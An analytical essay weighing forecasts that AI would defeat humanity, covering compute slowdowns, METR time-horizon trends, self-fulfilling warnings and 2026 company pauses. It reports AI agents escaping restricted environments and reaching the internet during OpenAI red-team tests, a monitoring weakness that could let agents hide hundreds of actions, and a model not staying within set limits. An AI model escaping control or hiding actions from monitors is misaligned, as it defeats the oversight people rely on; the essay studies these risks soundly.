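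People could also lose control to other people. A general or the head of an AI company might seize power by using obedient AIs to do the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused. This would not be an AI takeover attempt, since the AIs would be doing what their users wanted.

| Reading | People hand over control by degrees | People seize power with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Untested, because nobody fights | Some support, if the side with the far more capable AI wins |
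| Trend | Supported, if AI's chance in a contest would rise as people handed over more | Untested by a single coup |
| Ability | Fulfilled once AIs could stop people taking control back | Some support, though the AIs had human help |
| Contest | Neither fulfilled nor refuted | Not fulfilled, because people won |
| Deadline | Fulfilled only if "winning" includes control that nobody fought over | Refuted if the date passes and people still control the AIs |

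A gradual loss of control could still end in a contest. If people eventually tried to take back the power stations and the AIs resisted, the contest would come late, when the AIs were most likely to win. The forecast, read as a prediction about a contest, would then probably come true.

An AI might still win after a coup, because the new rulers would depend on AIs that could turn on them later. To prevent that, the rulers would have to keep every later AI obedient or stop building new ones.

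Anyone who mainly worries about ordinary people losing control has reason to fear both routes. Neither route is evidence that a misaligned AI would beat humanity in a fight, so adding their probabilities to a forecast about such a fight would be a mistake.

### Delays, stops and ceilings

AI progress might level off before any AI could win. The halt might be permanent, or it might only delay the point at which an AI could win. AIs might also keep getting more intelligent but reach a ceiling beyond which extra intelligence no longer improves their chance of winning. A permanent halt or a low enough ceiling would refute the claim that AI would eventually win, but a delay would not.

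When a trend stalls, it takes a long time to tell whether it has stopped or is only delayed. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and today's airliners fly no faster. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, because it was noisy and burned too much fuel. AI resembles aircraft in that each advance has cost far more than the last, so progress could stall for lack of money long before it reached a physical limit. Unlike a faster aircraft, though, a better AI may help engineers design the next one.

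*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a delay could last. It uses METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on the computing power used for training and the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need computing power. So if the growth rate of computing power halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

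OpenAI's spending forecasts implied that its computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. If so, AI would manage one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years. These dates are based on growth rates from 2019 to 2025. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't avoid the delay by making up for the missing computers.

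Four extra years would help people who used them to improve their defences. But a shortage of computers would also leave defenders with fewer and weaker AIs, so the capability gap might shrink less than you would expect from the delay.

### What the trends can show

Measurements so far show no sign of a stall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about a year. At the slower rate, this would take just over two years. The analysis predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error.

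It will be hard to tell whether that happens. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Even after more than doubling the number, METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. If scores stopped rising now, it could be because the test had run out of hard tasks. A real slowdown could also go unnoticed for the same reason.

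The individual figures are also rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which it discussed in January 2026, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. In March METR suggested that correcting for errors in the assumed length of tasks might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60 percent. The tasks mostly involve software, and horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

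Better measurements still might not reveal a coming stall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its final level is still growing at 90 percent of its original rate, a slowdown too small to detect with error bars as wide as METR's.

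Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year while companies kept adding computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points to the index. The paper also uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If companies stopped adding computers and algorithms kept improving at that rate, the index would rise by about 7 points a year, half its recent pace.

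Even that might be optimistic, because new algorithms might help less without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped most in the largest runs.

### Whether AI research can sustain itself

AI could escape a shortage of computers or researchers if it improved itself fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added people or computers. They multiply three quantities, and progress speeds up by itself if:

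(return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The last quantity is estimated at about 6.5, with capability measured on Epoch's index. The middle quantity, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

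They estimate the true figure has been about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. To reach 15 percent, Claude would need to have made them about nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even four is probably too high.

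But the figure seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, its AI made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) mention several well-known researchers who think that AI working on its own has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

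*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, however, that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. Two of the economists behind the 15 percent calculation wrote in a note for METR that the evidence for a fizzle was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

As long as the feedback is below the threshold, fast progress depends on adding computers. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 390. Even if chips became ten times as energy-efficient in that time, running them all would take 39 times as much electricity. Data centres already face local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

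Memory is another limit. AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

These limits make a delay quite likely, because power stations and factories can't multiply 390-fold in five years. They are weaker evidence for a permanent stop, since new power stations and factories keep opening. A stop would be more likely if investors lost patience because AI earned too little to pay for the next generation.

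### How much more intelligence could achieve

MIRI argues that there is no reason for AI to stop at human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The birth canal limits how large human brains can grow, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

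This is good evidence that AIs can become more intelligent than people, but it doesn't settle how much the extra intelligence would achieve. A child who has learned to play noughts and crosses correctly never loses, so even a superintelligence could only draw against that child. Weather forecasting is limited too, because small errors in today's measurements grow until a detailed forecast more than about two weeks ahead is hardly better than the average for the season, and a cleverer forecaster can't recover measurements that nobody took.

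Go shows the opposite danger. People had studied the game for more than two thousand years and were still a long way from the best possible play. People could be just as far from the best possible performance in computer security or persuasion without knowing it.

A takeover would probably include tasks of both kinds, and those that need physical experiments would be the hardest to speed up. MIRI expect a superintelligence to treat every experiment like a space probe. Google's programmers can test several designs in a day, while engineers who build space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because a real test costs so much. But a simulation is only as accurate as the rules in it, and for a new disease or material somebody may have to discover those rules through slow experiments first.

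A ceiling might also be too high to protect people. Suppose that extra intelligence stopped helping once an AI had a 40 percent chance of winning. Each attempt would probably fail, but if three AIs made independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 percent. People would face the same odds if AI progress stopped permanently at that level.

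## Whether the warning changes the outcome

AI progress could also slow because people believed the warnings about it. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what they do. It can be self-defeating, as when a radio station predicts a jam on the main road and drivers take other routes, so the jam never forms. It can also be self-fulfilling, as when customers hear that a bank is about to fail and make it fail by rushing to withdraw their money.

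### Announcing a risk that people react to

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can be correct even if people's reactions to it change the outcome.

Suppose the true risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the announced risk (the numbers are invented). Without any warning, the risk is 80 percent. If a forecaster works this out and announces 80 percent, alarmed people take precautions that cut the risk to 32 percent. If the forecaster announces 32 percent instead, people take fewer precautions and the risk is about 61 percent.

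| Announced risk | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 32% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

Only an announcement of 50 percent comes true. The announced number *a* must equal 0.8 − 0.6*a*, so 1.6*a* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5.

The proof requires the quantity to stay within fixed limits, as a probability does, and to respond continuously, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes it jump. A graph of the true risk against the announced risk shows why. At an announcement of 0 percent, the true risk can't be lower than announced, and at 100 percent it can't be higher. An unbroken line between those two points must somewhere meet the diagonal where the two risks are equal.

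To find the crossing, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If they reacted half as strongly as in the example, the correct announcement would be about 62 percent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist at all unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

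The continuity condition is doubtful for AI, because governments often make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose they ban advanced AI if the announced risk is 50 percent or more, and otherwise do nothing. The true risk is 5 percent with the ban and 80 percent without it. Every announcement below 50 percent is then too low, and every other announcement is too high.

The accurate forecast may also not be the safest one to announce. In the table, announcing 100 percent leaves people with a risk of 20 percent, while the accurate forecast leaves them with 50 percent. A forecaster who cares more about survival than about being right therefore has a reason to exaggerate. But if people suspect this and react half as strongly, announcing 100 percent lowers the risk only to 50 percent, and people will probably discount honest forecasters too.

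### Which forecasts a successful warning would defeat

In the earlier example, there is a 40 percent chance that anyone builds a superintelligence and a 95 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. If warnings led governments to halve the chance that anyone builds one, the overall chance that everyone is killed would fall from 38 to 19 percent, even though the 95 percent would stay the same.

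A successful ban would prove "AI will defeat humanity by 2045" false, however good the reasons for that forecast were, but it would not prove "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" false, because nobody would have built the system.

People could also respond to the warning by building AI more carefully. If somebody then built a superintelligence and everyone lived, Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast could still be true only because it is limited to AI built with present methods. Better defences would change the win curve, so the contest reading could be false even if a contest took place.

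### Scoring a warning that people heeded

When people heed a warning and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster can say the warning worked while a critic can say there was never any danger, and the outcome does little to show who is right.

Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent when people ignore the warning and 10 percent when they act on it. If they ignore the warning and no catastrophe follows, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50 to 33 percent. If they act on it and no catastrophe follows, the probability falls only to 47 percent.

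Better evidence comes from what people find while taking precautions, and from what happens to those who don't take any. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. They found many real faults, so the warning had some basis. But countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests the worst forecasts were exaggerated.

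The evidence about the ozone layer is stronger. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, and in 1985 researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. After governments agreed to phase out the gases, measurements showed less chlorine in the upper atmosphere and early signs of recovery. The harm had begun before people acted, which showed that the danger was real.

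With AI, researchers could compare companies that slowed down with companies that didn't. They could also run a model in a sealed environment with its safeguards switched off and observe what it did. In the even-odds example, suppose people found a serious fault while taking precautions, and that finding one was four times as likely if the danger was real. The probability that the danger was real would rise to 78 percent, even though no catastrophe had happened.

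### What companies and governments did in 2026

Employees of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The head of Anthropic took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

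| Date in 2026 | Response | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
| September 20 | OpenAI begins to pause training of its most capable models | A model had got onto the internet |
| By September 28 | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| September 29 | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord | Hard to separate, as it followed both the incidents and Amodei's essay |
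| November 30 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Other decisions went the opposite way. In February, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

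OpenAI's 11-day pause ended on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws they had used. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

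These discoveries are good evidence that the pause dealt with a real danger of escape, though they don't show that an escaped model could have defeated anyone. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier in the year by outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

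Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, begin moving more than 100 other employees, and fix over 18,000 internal security flaws. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was still not good enough in January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research to make later models more capable.

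On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### How much time the delays bought

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods.

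Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects the waiting period to matter more. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain. He assumes that the waiting period applies for as long as progress is rapid.

| Waiting period before a new model can help build its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
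| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard the problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the chance of disaster depends on people's choices and objects to treating it as fixed. He thinks the right choices could make it very small. But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

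Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China they are serious. If China refused a deal, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

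There is also some doubt about whether Anthropic gave anything up. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic released two new models on November 9 and began trading on the stock market ten days later. But it had already mentioned the delay on October 26 in its share-sale documents, which listed slower progress as a risk to investors. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, even if Anthropic chose a convenient day to publicise it.

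### Forecasts or incidents

Forecasts of an AI victory had been public for years without causing a pause at a leading company. OpenAI paused in September after one of its own models got out, so an incident rather than a forecast prompted that pause. Anthropic's delay looks like the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

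The two causes are hard to separate even there. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace, and wrote that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to them. His other reason was that AI was already speeding up the development of AI. That reason is partly an observation and partly a forecast of where the speedup would lead.

The alarm over the incident also depended on a forecast. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who expected AI to stay at its present level could have read the same reports and recommended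 only better security.

That forecast can be scored even if people heed it, because it is about what agents could do. Between March and September 2027, testers could put the latest agents in a large simulated network protected by the defences in use at the time, and measure how much of the network the agents captured. If the agents did badly, the forecast's date was wrong, whatever precautions companies had taken with their real systems. A simulation would only approximate the internet, but it would be better evidence than the absence of an attack.

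The timing of a warning also affects whether people can use it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and researchers could have learned little from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the early warnings failed partly because companies could have done little with the extra time. A supporter of an earlier pause could reply that governments might have used the time to negotiate, and negotiating doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

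### When a warning speeds up the race

A warning about AI's power can also make people hurry to build it, especially if they believe only half of the warning, and this can be worse than no warning at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that pays no attention to AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it becomes convinced that superintelligence would defeat any enemy, but thinks its own engineers could control it, the government may start a crash programme to build it and raise the chance to 30 percent. If the government is also convinced that nobody could control superintelligence, it may stop, and the chance may fall to 2 percent.

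*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is partly an attempt to manage this race. They expect that any country close to building superintelligence alone would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project. The rivals might start with spies or cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think countries could make it stable, for example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would be less likely to start a wider war.

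The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this would happen by default. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he argues that each country would have to believe that its rivals took superintelligence seriously and would attack. North Korea bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and it was right. Even a real threat of sabotage could fail to deter countries that didn't believe it. He also thinks that sabotage might gain only a few months, and that a country racing for superintelligence could provoke a rival that had not been trying very hard.

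It is unclear whether AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but fear of one, even if it is impossible, could provoke the attacks that Patell and Guest warn of or lead other governments to take more risks with their own AI to keep up. Researchers differ greatly on how likely an attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Other governments might also fail to distinguish a company from its country. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

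Companies' expectations about each other can be self-fulfilling too. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Suppose every AI company is a tracker and will slow down if it expects most of the others to. A believable forecast that all of them will slow down, or that none will, then comes true. Saying that a slowdown is impossible could therefore help prevent one. Outside evaluators could help start one by showing each company that the others are keeping their promises.

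The warning might fail to slow the race if even one company ignored it, since that company could speed up to overtake rivals that were slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which hopes to lead the industry and persuade others to copy its safety practices. He thinks that by leading, Anthropic also persuades them to race towards superintelligence.

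### Whether people respond badly to shocks

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a frightening incident to save humanity. Kraus quotes their statement that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks" and objects that assessing this claim would take a whole book. People can respond to the same shock both well and badly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, which dealt directly with how the hijackers had taken control. The United States also invaded Iraq, which had not taken part in the attacks.

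The events of 2026 are a small test of their view. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about agents and let the test continue. In September, after the break-in, the company began pausing training of its best models on the day one of them got onto the internet. It used the pause to find and repair the kind of flaws that had let the model out. This quick, well-aimed response counts against the idea that people don't learn from shocks.

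The response has been small, which favors Yudkowsky and Soares's view. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, Anthropic's delay may set dangerous AI back by less than a week, and the White House accord is not binding. The United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this is far short of the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want.

However, the shock was also small. A company that stops all its work for years after an incident that hurt nobody would be overreacting, unless it already accepted the forecast of something much worse. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what people would do after an AI had killed thousands.

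Yudkowsky and Soares could make their view easier to test by saying, before the next incident, what a good response would be. For example, they might predict that if an AI acting without permission kills more than 100 people, the United States and China will still have no binding limit on training a year later.
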